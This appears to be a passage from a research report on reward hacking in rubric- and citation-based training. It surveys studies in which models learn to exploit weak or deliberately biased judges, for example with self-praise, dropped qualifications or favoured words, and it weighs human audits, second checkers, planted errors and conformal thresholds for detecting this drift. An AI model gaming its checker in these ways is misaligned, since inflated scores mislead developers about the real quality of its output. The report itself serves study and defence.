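*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the clearest measurement of growing error. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. One judge decided which criteria an answer met, and its verdicts determined the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training.

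Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
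| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. This widening gap between the checker's score and a reference judgement is what this report calls drift. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical questions, so using a larger model did not prevent it.

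Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and the strong one about 5%. From that twofold difference, the weak judge's error grew during training while the strong judge's did not. On science the initial gap was wider, at about 20% against 6%. The error can grow even if the judge gets no worse because, as in the contamination trap, false improvements can become a larger share of the total as real ones run out.

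The model trained with the weak judge still improved at first on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose until update 200, but by update 450 it had lost a quarter of that gain. A developer who watched only the training reward would have missed this decline and continued training. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

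Across all four runs, the training judges wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. In 33% of these cases, the answer met only one part of a criterion that required several. In 21%, it addressed the right topic without meeting the criterion. In 18%, the judge inferred a claim the answer didn't make, and in 17%, the answer lacked a supporting element such as a reason, a contrast or a qualifier. These errors closely resemble partial support, topical overlap and lost qualifications in citation checking, although the judges checked what an answer contained rather than whether a source supported it.

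None of these types of error came to dominate. The weak judge produced about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but each type's share was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. In the simple arithmetic, the type with the highest acceptance rate should displace the others. Perhaps the judges accepted these types at similar rates, or a few hundred updates were too few for the shares to diverge.

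The measurement has weaknesses, since the panel's language models may share errors with the training judges and each configuration ran only once. However, requiring all three panel models to reject a criterion makes the error count conservative, and the HealthBench decline is consistent with the panel's results.

The panel preferred the answers of the model given medical training with the strong judge on 86% of questions when it used the rubric. When it judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78% of questions. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise. Better checking would not fix this problem. Even a perfect citation checker would leave a similar gap between its scores and overall quality, because it measures only whether sources support the claims that cite them.

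### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many weaknesses, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias, using a second judge that gave a bonus to answers with a particular feature: certain words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, with one bias at a time, and tracked the ordinary reward separately from the bonus.

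The model began exploiting the bias in six of the eight runs, starting somewhere between update 68 and update 478. In nearly all of those runs, the share of answers with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 updates. The model never learned to exploit blessings in one dataset or the fixed format in the other, and Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that it produced them too rarely for training to reinforce them. Likewise, in the arithmetic for a blind spot, a share that starts at zero stays at zero, because growth multiplies the existing share.

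Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following dataset, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at update 116. Exploitation of self-praise, which was much less common in successful answers, began at update 478. If this carries over to citations, it is worrying, because a statement that drops a condition may appear in an otherwise well-supported answer, and training would then reinforce the omission along with everything the model got right.

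The damage varied by test and by bias. On an instruction-following test, the original model scored 31.7 and training with the ordinary judge raised that to 33.3, while the three runs that exploited a bias in the judge scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8 and ordinary training raised that to 47.4. Two of the biased runs still finished slightly above the original, at 43.2 and 44.4, but the self-praise run fell to 36.1. Training with an exploitable judge can therefore leave a model better or worse than it started, though all three biased runs scored below ordinary training on both tests.

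### Hundreds of updates or three rounds

These experiments apply much more feedback than START does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a batch of answers, the judge scores them, and the weights change slightly before the model writes the next batch. The weak-judge medical run had repeated this cycle about 450 times by its last HealthBench score. START collects its answers at the start of each round and trains on that fixed set, so TRUE filtered answers from only three versions of the model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats filtering for self-training and online reinforcement learning as separate uses of an automatic scorer.

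Training on fresh answers can reinforce a fault as it develops. If an early update makes a convenient omission slightly more common, the next batch contains more examples of it for the judge to reward. A fixed set of answers can reinforce only the faults it already contains, and a wording that first appears after START's last round is never reinforced.

The number of rounds is still a poor guide to the total pressure. One round covers many examples and can change a model a lot, as START's first round did. In the earlier log-odds formula, one large push has the same effect as ten pushes a tenth of the size, provided the score advantages stay the same. So three rounds of START aren't comparable to three updates, and if an exploit takes hold after 68 updates, that count can't be converted into rounds.

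Two of the studies compared the methods directly. In the study by Pham and colleagues, DPO on a fixed set of pairs raised copying by 15 points and shortened answers by a quarter, while GRPO without a penalty raised copying by 34 points and shortened answers by four-fifths. In the study by Roit and colleagues, training once on filtered summaries raised the checker's acceptance rate by 11 points and human acceptance by 4, which is within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning with the weaker penalty raised the two rates by 31 and 29 points. The filtered summaries came from the news dataset rather than from the model, so they are only loosely comparable to START. In both studies, training on fixed data produced smaller changes of every kind, good and bad, than reinforcement learning did.

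Three rounds of filtering alone would therefore probably cause less drift than hundreds of updates against the same checker. START is harder to compare, because each of its rounds also includes preference training on new pairs sorted partly with TRUE. None of these experiments repeated preference training on fresh pairs. Nobody has yet measured how quickly errors build up, under repeated filtering or under reinforcement learning, when models are trained to cite.

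## Which independent checks would detect the drift?

To measure how errors build up, developers need judgements of support that aren't used in training. The training checker can't provide these, because its pass rate can rise while full support falls, as it did in the worked example with three kinds of statement.

Validating the checker once, before training, isn't enough, because the faults it can catch become rarer during training. In the same example, the checker catches 66% of inadequately supported statements before training and about 10% after three rounds.

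### A human audit in every round

The most direct check is for people to read a random sample of the statements that the checker accepted in each round. The model should answer the same questions from the same passages in each round, since a harder set of questions could look like drift, and those questions should stay out of the training data. Reading a sample of rejected statements as well would let developers estimate both of the checker's error rates.

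Readers need three labels: full, partial and no support. Suppose that in the worked example every blind-spot statement has partial support and every detectably bad statement has no support. Among the statements accepted from the first three versions of the model, 70%, 72% and 70% have full support, so a yes-or-no audit of full support would show almost no change. But the share with partial support rises from 24% to 27% and then 30%, as these statements replace those with no support. A score that gives half a point for partial support would even improve, from 82% to 85%.

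Small changes like these require large samples. To compare two rounds in which the true shares of partial support are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of statements needed from each is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 15% to 20%, $n$ is about 900. An audit the size of START's, with perhaps 150 statements per system, could reliably detect a rise from 15% only if the rate reached about 28%.

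The formula assumes independent statements, but faults often cluster within an answer. If readers judge five statements from each answer, and labels within an answer have a correlation of 0.2, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.8, to about 1,600 statements. Taking one statement from each of 900 answers avoids the increase.

Comparing rounds that are further apart also helps. In the worked example, detecting the rise in partial support between the first and second batches would take about 2,300 statements from each, while detecting the rise between the first and third would take about 800 from each.

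### Why readers should not see the checker's verdict

Readers shouldn't know which round a statement comes from or whether the checker accepted it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much seeing a verdict can affect readers' judgements. It compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on cited answers from 45 systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The assessors worked from scratch on some topics and saw GPT-4o's label first on others.

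| Condition | Topics | Judgements | Human and GPT-4o labels match | "No support": human / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 22 | 6,742 | 56% | 35% / 18% |
| GPT-4o's label visible | 14 | 4,165 | 72% | 31% / 19% |

Different topics may explain part of the rise in agreement. The assessors also kept overruling GPT-4o's worst mistakes. They chose "no support" where it had chosen "full support" in 5.9% of cases when they labeled from scratch and 6.3% when they could see its label. The rise in agreement therefore came from fewer mild disagreements, and mild disagreements matter most in an audit of partial support.

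*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured a stronger effect in a pre-registered experiment in which 410 annotators assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. The majority view of five annotators overlapped with GPT-4's labels 40% of the time without its suggestions and 81 to 87% of the time with them. GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when it was graded against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same. The effect on a citation audit would probably be smaller, because judging support is less subjective than choosing themes, but it would still hide drift by making the checker look more accurate than it is.

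Hiding the verdict may slow readers down. In a small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to label emotions in text without seeing a model's labels. But Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions saved no time, although their assisted annotators also had to answer an extra question. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a useful compromise, in which annotators see the model's output only after recording their own judgement. The output sometimes revealed examples that people had missed. An audit could use the first judgement to measure drift and the later comparison to find readers' mistakes.

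### How far people disagree

Human labels are an imperfect reference. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge from scratch 537 of the cases on which an assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. On topics where the assessors had not seen GPT-4o's label, this person agreed with the assessor 31% of the time and with GPT-4o 51% of the time. These cases were all in dispute, so people would agree more often on ordinary statements.

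Some assessors overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o made other mistakes, such as ignoring information at the end of a sentence, which is where the added claim about strokes appears in the drug example.

Readers' errors make drift harder to detect even if the error rates stay constant. Suppose readers recognise 70% of partly supported statements and wrongly apply that label to 10% of the others. If the true share of partly supported statements rises from 15% to 20%, the measured share rises only from 19% to 22%, and the audit needs about 2,800 statements per round instead of 900 to detect the change. Adding a second reader, with a third to settle disagreements, may therefore help more than enlarging the sample.

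The 2025 track kept the three labels and planned separate human and automatic assessments (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). To save money, assessors in both years judged only the first passage cited for each sentence. An audit of a citation loop should show readers every cited passage, because two passages together may support a statement that neither supports alone.

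### A second checker

Another automatic checker costs much less than human readers and can grade every answer. But it can reveal drift only if it rejects faults that the training checker accepts.

Between rounds 3 and 10 of the worked example, the share of fully supported statements falls from 70% to 51%. A second checker that accepts 85% of good statements and 20% of statements in the training checker's blind spot would give a clear warning, because its pass rate would fall from 65% to 53%. If it accepted 80% of the blind-spot statements instead, its pass rate would fall by less than one point, from 83.4% to 82.5%.

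A test of the second checker should therefore measure how often it accepts statements that the training checker wrongly accepted. The human audit supplies these statements, and 100 of them would give an estimate with a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. The overall agreement rate between the two checkers is a poor substitute, because they can agree on thousands of easy statements whether or not they make the same mistakes on the few that matter.

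Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for whether they had the same developer.

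*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested entailment, which is closer to citation checking. Nine language models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, although fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

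Kohli expressed the overlap as an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.18, so the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and prompting the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

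The test probably overstates the problem somewhat, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and the majority view on those pairs may not be the only reasonable answer. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar problem in newer models that chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of three frontier models, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, can therefore provide much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

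Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of only 0.07). Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority vote's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models alone reached 93.3%. Weak judges can be independent because they make many unrelated mistakes. A useful second checker has to differ from the training checker and be accurate where that checker fails.

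A low correlation between judges' votes can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a shared weakness by reversing the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias had favoured the response that the original label rejected. As they reversed more labels, up to 20%, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but the accuracy of its strongest majority decisions fell to 79%. The votes alone couldn't reveal this problem, so Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted labels to check for shared errors. Their own methods needed about 100 such labels.

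None of these studies included TRUE. A modern language model may miss many of the same errors as TRUE or only a few, so anyone repeating START would have to measure the overlap directly.

### The same answers under five checkers

Even a good second checker's score depends heavily on how strict the checker is. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave five checkers the same cited answers to scientific questions. Four open models had written the answers, using either a simple baseline or the prompts of two research systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The most lenient checker flagged about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest flagged about 18%.

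Goo and colleagues also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, 3 billion parameters | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

The strict checkers rejected many sound claims, which explains much of their higher unsupported rate. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa so that each caught the same share of unsupported claims, the three separated good claims from bad about equally well. The second checker, its prompt and its threshold should therefore stay the same in every round, because changing any of them could alter the score more than several rounds of training would. Goo and colleagues also warn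 that showing a checker only the start of a passage inflates the unsupported rate severalfold.

The checkers also disagreed about individual citations. On 300 cited sentences, agreement between pairs of the three checkers was 0.90 to 0.96 for supported citations but only 0.27 to 0.30 for unsupported ones. The score for unsupported citations is twice the number that both checkers flag, divided by the sum of their separate totals. For example, AttrScore flagged about 13 of the 300 and DeBERTa about 53, and 9 were flagged by both, so their score is 18/66, or 0.27.

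Disagreement between two checkers is a reason for a person to look at the statement, but it doesn't show that either checker is right. Six models proposed labels for Leung and colleagues' benchmark. When they disagreed about factual support, none matched the human reviewer's decisions more than 67% of the time.

### Planted errors

Developers can also test the checker on errors they introduce deliberately. They start with statements that people have confirmed are fully supported, then make one small change to each. They remove a condition to test for lost qualifications, or add a plausible detail to test for partial support. To test for topical overlap, they keep the statement but replace the cited passage with another on the same subject, much as Verma did with legal citations.

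Each blind spot needs its own test set, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. If a checker caught 95% of the errors in 18 sets but only 10% in another, its average over all 19 would still be about 90%. Leung and colleagues' edit types are a useful starting list for these sets.

A person should confirm that each change really creates a fault. Removing "in patients under 60" from the accurate drug statement makes it too broad, but removing "in a 12-week trial" leaves a statement that the passage still supports. The sets also need controls, such as harmless rewordings of the original statements, because otherwise a checker that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

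Developers can estimate $a_B/a_G$, the factor by which a blind spot grows or shrinks in each round, by comparing the planted faults with the controls. This can warn them before they train anything. They need about 200 faulty statements and 200 controls for each blind spot to tell a 90% acceptance rate from an 80% one.

After each round, developers should plant new errors in the latest model's own statements, because a fixed checker would give the same verdicts on a repeated test. If training has taught the model to use wording that the checker tends to accept, the checker's acceptance rates for both planted errors and controls may have changed, and so may the growth factor.

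Planted errors cover only the faults that someone thought to plant, and they don't show how often the model makes those faults on its own. For example, a checker might miss every dropped age limit while the model almost never drops one. The human audit has neither limit, but it needs many more statements to find a rare fault.

### Copying, length and correctness

A program can detect some warning signs without judging whether the passages support an answer's claims. It can track how much of each answer is copied from the passages, how long the answers are and how many claims they make. If reference answers exist, it can also track correctness. These measures would have exposed the short extracts that Pham and colleagues' model learned to write, and correctness was the clearest warning sign in START's results.

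They are much less sensitive to a lost qualification. Dropping the age limit from the drug statement removes only a few words, barely changes how much the statement copies and may not affect a correctness score. Word overlap is an especially poor guide to support. Goo and colleagues found that scientific claims had an average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.064 with passages that supported them and 0.055 with passages that contradicted them.

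A more specific measure would count how many of the conditions in a cited passage also appear in the statement, including age limits, dates and words such as "only" or "except". A drop from one round to the next would help readers decide where to check, but it wouldn't prove that support had got worse, since some conditions belong to parts of the passage that the statement doesn't use.

None of these measures can show whether the model used the passage it cites. Testing that requires changing or removing the passage and asking the model the same question again.

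### A threshold with a guarantee

Goo and colleagues propose a method to control how many unsupported citations go undetected, even with an imperfect checker. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from examples with known answers. It works with any checker that scores how likely a passage is to support a statement.

Developers first collect $n$ statements that people have labelled as unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest. They choose $\alpha$, the share of unsupported statements they are willing to miss, and calculate

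$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The $k$-th lowest score becomes the threshold $\tau$, and a person reviews every new statement that scores $\tau$ or less.

Suppose nine unsupported statements score 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.62. If developers want to catch 80% of such statements, then $\alpha$ is 0.2, $k$ is 8 and $\tau$ is 0.41. A new unsupported statement of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places it scores no higher than 0.41, so the rule catches it with a probability of at least 80%. Nine examples are too few for a 95% target, because $k$ would be 10 and there is no tenth score.

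The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the scores or the quality of the checker. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may do worse. In Goo and colleagues' tests on labelled data, catch rates matched the targets of 90%, 94% and 98%. The rounding matters most in small samples. With 25 calibration statements and a 90% target, a simple percentile caught 85%, while the conformal rule caught 92%.

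However, the guarantee depends on new unsupported statements resembling those in the calibration set. Goo and colleagues calibrated the threshold with passages that came from the right scientific paper but did not contain the answer. The checker gave these an average score of 0.20. They then tested 71 unsupported claims from another dataset, whose passages were on topic and often contradicted the claim. The checker gave these claims an average score of 0.50, and a threshold meant to catch 90% of them caught only 37%.

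Training against a checker can cause the same kind of failure, because it favours faulty statements that score well. The falling catch rate in the worked example illustrates this. Goo and colleagues leave the study of systems that learn to exploit the checker to future work.

Recalibrating on faults from the latest model restores the guarantee, but people have to review more citations. In Goo and colleagues' harder test, restoring the 90% catch rate meant raising the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83. People would then have to review about 46% of the citations in the research systems' answers, up from 3 to 6%. If a checker scores statements that drop an age limit as highly as accurate ones, no threshold can separate them, and the guarantee holds only because people review nearly everything.

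Goo and colleagues suggest labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the new system. In a citation loop, that sample would be biased, because it would leave out the high-scoring unsupported statements that the old threshold missed. Developers need to label a random sample of all statements, but only the unsupported ones count towards the calibration size. If 30% of statements are unsupported, as in the worked example after three rounds, developers would have to label about 670 statements in every round to find 200 unsupported ones.

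### What each check covers and costs

The sample sizes below assume independent statements and accurate human labels.

| Check | Blind spots covered | Main gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind human audit | All three, plus unexpected faults, if readers notice them | Small changes and rare faults | About 900 statements per round to detect a rise from 15% to 20% |
| Second checker | Those it does not share with the training checker | Shared blind spots | Cheap to run, plus about 100 human-confirmed false acceptances to measure the overlap |
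| Planted errors | Topical overlap, lost qualifications and partial support, with a separate set for each | Faults nobody planted, and how often the model makes each fault | About 200 faulty statements and 200 controls per set |
| Copying, length and correctness | None directly; they detect copying, shrinking answers and lost content | Most lost qualifications | Almost free, apart from reference answers |
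| Conformal threshold | Those in the calibration sample, if the checker scores them below sound statements | Faults that become more common after calibration | About 200 faulty statements per recalibration, plus human review of everything flagged |

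## Which changes to the loop limit the drift?

In the worked example, the checker passes 90% of blind-spot statements but only 80% of good ones, so blind-spot statements become more common relative to good ones. Developers can remove that advantage by changing what the filter accepts. They can also limit the drift without removing the advantage, for example by training for fewer rounds.

### Testing whether the model used the passage

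One option is to replace the outside checker with context ablation, which means removing part of a model's input and measuring how its output changes. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used it to score citations. Let $r$ be a statement, $C$ all the source sentences that the model received, and $E$ the ones that the statement cites. The reward is

$$[\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)] + [\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)] = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

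The first bracket is large if removing the cited sentences makes the model less likely to write the statement, and the second is large if the model is still likely to write it when given only the cited sentences. All the probabilities come from the language model itself.

Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already cited well. For each statement they sampled ten citations and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised average citation F1 on five sets of long documents from 73.8% to 77.5%. Preference training alone, on 2,000 questions with the original citations as the rejected examples, raised it to 77.9%, and doing both raised it to 79.1%. Correctness barely changed. GPT-4o graded the citations and had no part in the reward, so these gains are better evidence than a checker's score on its own selections. Scores rose in each of three rounds of training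 with new questions, though mostly in the first.

In these training pairs, the preferred and rejected answers contain the same statements and differ only in their citations, so the reward can do little to favour one wording over another. In START, a dropped age limit could spread through that kind of preference. But the reward also can't restore an age limit that a statement has already lost.

Citing more text tends to raise the reward. Chuang and colleagues countered this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were about as long as the preferred ones. On one set of questions, training without this correction nearly doubled the length of citations and lowered F1 from 64.1% to 60.5%, while training with it raised F1 to 71.5%. Even with the correction, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 brought F1 back down to 64.4%.

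A more basic limit is that a passage can cause a statement without supporting it. *ContextCite* (2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a fact in its source and writes something false. Removing the source would probably prevent the error, so context ablation would correctly identify the source as the cause. In the drug example, a model that reads the trial passage and omits the age limit depends on that passage as much as a model that reports it accurately. The added claim about strokes could also earn a high reward, because a sentence's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, and most of the words depend on the passage.

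Context ablation is better suited to topical overlap. If the model wrote from memory that doctors often prescribe the drug to older patients, removing the trial passage should barely change the statement's probability. But removing a passage that does support a statement may also have little effect if the model already knows the fact. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three open models on cybersecurity documents and then gave them passages from those documents. Three of the four attribution methods they tested, all based on the probability of the response, gave lower scores after the fine-tuning. The ranking of passages also changed, with agreement between the old and new rankings of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning changes a model in other ways too, so memorised facts may not explain the whole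 shift. Trinh and colleagues did not test SelfCite, but they warn that its reward could be misleading for this reason. The problem could grow in a loop that reuses its documents, as START does, because the model may gradually memorise them.

Context ablation therefore looks more useful as a second filter than as a replacement for the checker. Suppose the checker passes 80% of good statements and 90% of same-topic statements written from memory, while ablation passes 90% and 30%. If the two tests' verdicts are independent within each kind of statement, requiring both lowers the growth factor for same-topic statements from 1.125 to 0.375. Statements that drop an age limit depend on the passage just as accurate ones do, so their growth factor would stay at 1.125.

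Developers can also train a model to disclose what its answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions with and without a piece of outside information, such as a user's suggestion. They then trained the models to name that information only when the answer depended on it. For user suggestions, one 8-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 86%. Such training could help expose citations that a model added after answering from memory. But it does not reduce the influence of bad information, and a model can correctly name a passage that led it to a wrong answer.

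### Requiring exact quotations

A program can check without error whether a quotation appears in its source. If every statement has to include a quotation, a model can't pass the filter with an invented one. A judge still has to decide whether the quotation supports the statement.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the two steps separately. They gave 222 clinical questions to 14 models, along with relevant sections of four medical guidelines, and told the models to attach a copied quotation to every claim. A program looked for each quotation in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences. A language model then judged whether the quotations alone supported the claim. The last column of the table adds claims for which the judging model found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections.

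| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Almost all of Claude Opus 5's shortfall came from partial support, where the quotation backed only part of the claim. In one case, the model wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended aspirin without saying when to start. The search results suggest that the model had usually read the evidence and quoted too little of it. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts and mostly agreed with them.

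Exact quotation removes one kind of error from a training loop and makes another, the added claim, easier to see. A claim about strokes that the source doesn't make stands out beside a one-sentence quotation. But a genuine quotation can still leave out a qualification. The words "In a 12-week trial, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg" appear exactly in the trial passage, which continues "in patients under 60". A judge that reads only the quotation would rate a statement that omits the age limit as fully supported.

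Zhang and colleagues' judge was given only the question, the claim and the quotations, so it couldn't have caught a qualification cut in this way. A loop that used such a judge as its filter could train the model to end its quotations early. Giving the judge the surrounding sentences would fix this, but the result would again depend on how well the judge interprets a passage. Zhang and colleagues tested prompted models and did not train any, so it is unknown whether a model would learn to do this.

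### Retraining the checker

Training the checker on the faults it misses targets the bias directly. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) built a checker that matches parts of a claim to parts of its source, explains its verdict and names the type of error. They then tried to improve a 7-billion-parameter version over four rounds. In each round they measured its accuracy on six types of error and generated more test cases for the types it handled worst. In the first round they only added rules to the prompt, and in the other three they retrained the checker on the new cases.

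The table gives its F1 score on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearFacts, general claims | 65.2 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| FEVER, claims about Wikipedia | 90.7 | 92.3 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 68.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| HaluEval, errors by language models | 57.1 | 68.0 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| Average | 70.5 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.4 |

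The retraining mostly replaced the checker's weaknesses with different ones. In one case from TruthfulQA, the claim was that carrots significantly improve night vision in healthy adults, while the source said that extra vitamin A makes no measurable difference to people who already get enough. The checker rejected the claim before the retraining but accepted it after the third round. Yuan and colleagues think that training on swapped names and numbers had made the checker more likely to accept claims that omit qualifications. A citation loop that used the later version could therefore miss more of these omissions, even though the checker's average score had risen slightly.

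A smaller version, with 3 billion parameters, developed the opposite problem. For example, it rejected the claim that a policy aimed "to reduce emissions" when the source described a regulation meant to lower "greenhouse gas output", because it mistook the paraphrase for an exaggeration. Reinforcement learning had cut its false acceptances from 38.5% to 25.4% but raised its false rejections from 31.8% to 35.9%. Yuan and colleagues blame a reward that gave more credit for diagnosing an error than for recognising support. Catching more errors helps a loop overall, but because the checker now rejects more good statements, any kind of error it still misses grows relative to them if it passes more than 64% of the time, down from 68%.

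Letting the model and its checker learn from each other adds another risk. Suppose the checker accepts a statement that omits the source's age limit, and developers add that verdict to the checker's retraining data. The next checker then learns that such statements are supported. The model and the checker may agree more and more often while both move away from what a reader would accept.

Several systems update the grading criteria as the model trains. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), fixed criteria can stop distinguishing good answers from bad ones as the model changes, so its method alternates between training the model and training the generator of criteria. *EvoRubric* (2026) uses one model to write both the answers and new criteria, while keeping a permanent set of base criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a research agent, uses GPT-4.1 to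 write new criteria from the agent's current answers. When one model writes both, the answers and criteria are more likely to contain the same errors, and an outside model reduces that risk only if it makes different errors.

New labels from outside the loop are a stronger safeguard. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), a small model trained against a learned scorer for four rounds. In each round, a much larger model compared the small model's latest answers in place of human labellers, and a new scorer trained on those comparisons. The scorer's judgements moved closer to the larger model's from round to round, especially when the scorer trained on the labels from every round so far. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation of the scorer remained after the fourth. The experiment used general instructions rather than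 citation tasks, but it supports retraining a checker on outside judgements of the model's newest answers.

### Varying the criteria or the checker

A model can exploit a fixed target more easily than a changing one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rubrics for medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini judged answers during training, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to separate test questions.

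With a fixed rubric, the medical scores from both judges rose at first. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues then randomly removed some criteria from the reward at every step, removing the same ones for all answers to a question. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is removed. The next table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model with about half the criteria removed, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

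| Subject | Rubric | Reference judge's score | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Fixed | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medicine | Half removed | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science | Fixed | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science | Half removed | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the fixed rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. Removing near-duplicate criteria as a group helped a little more. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than the fixed rubric. Most configurations ran only once, so small differences may be chance.

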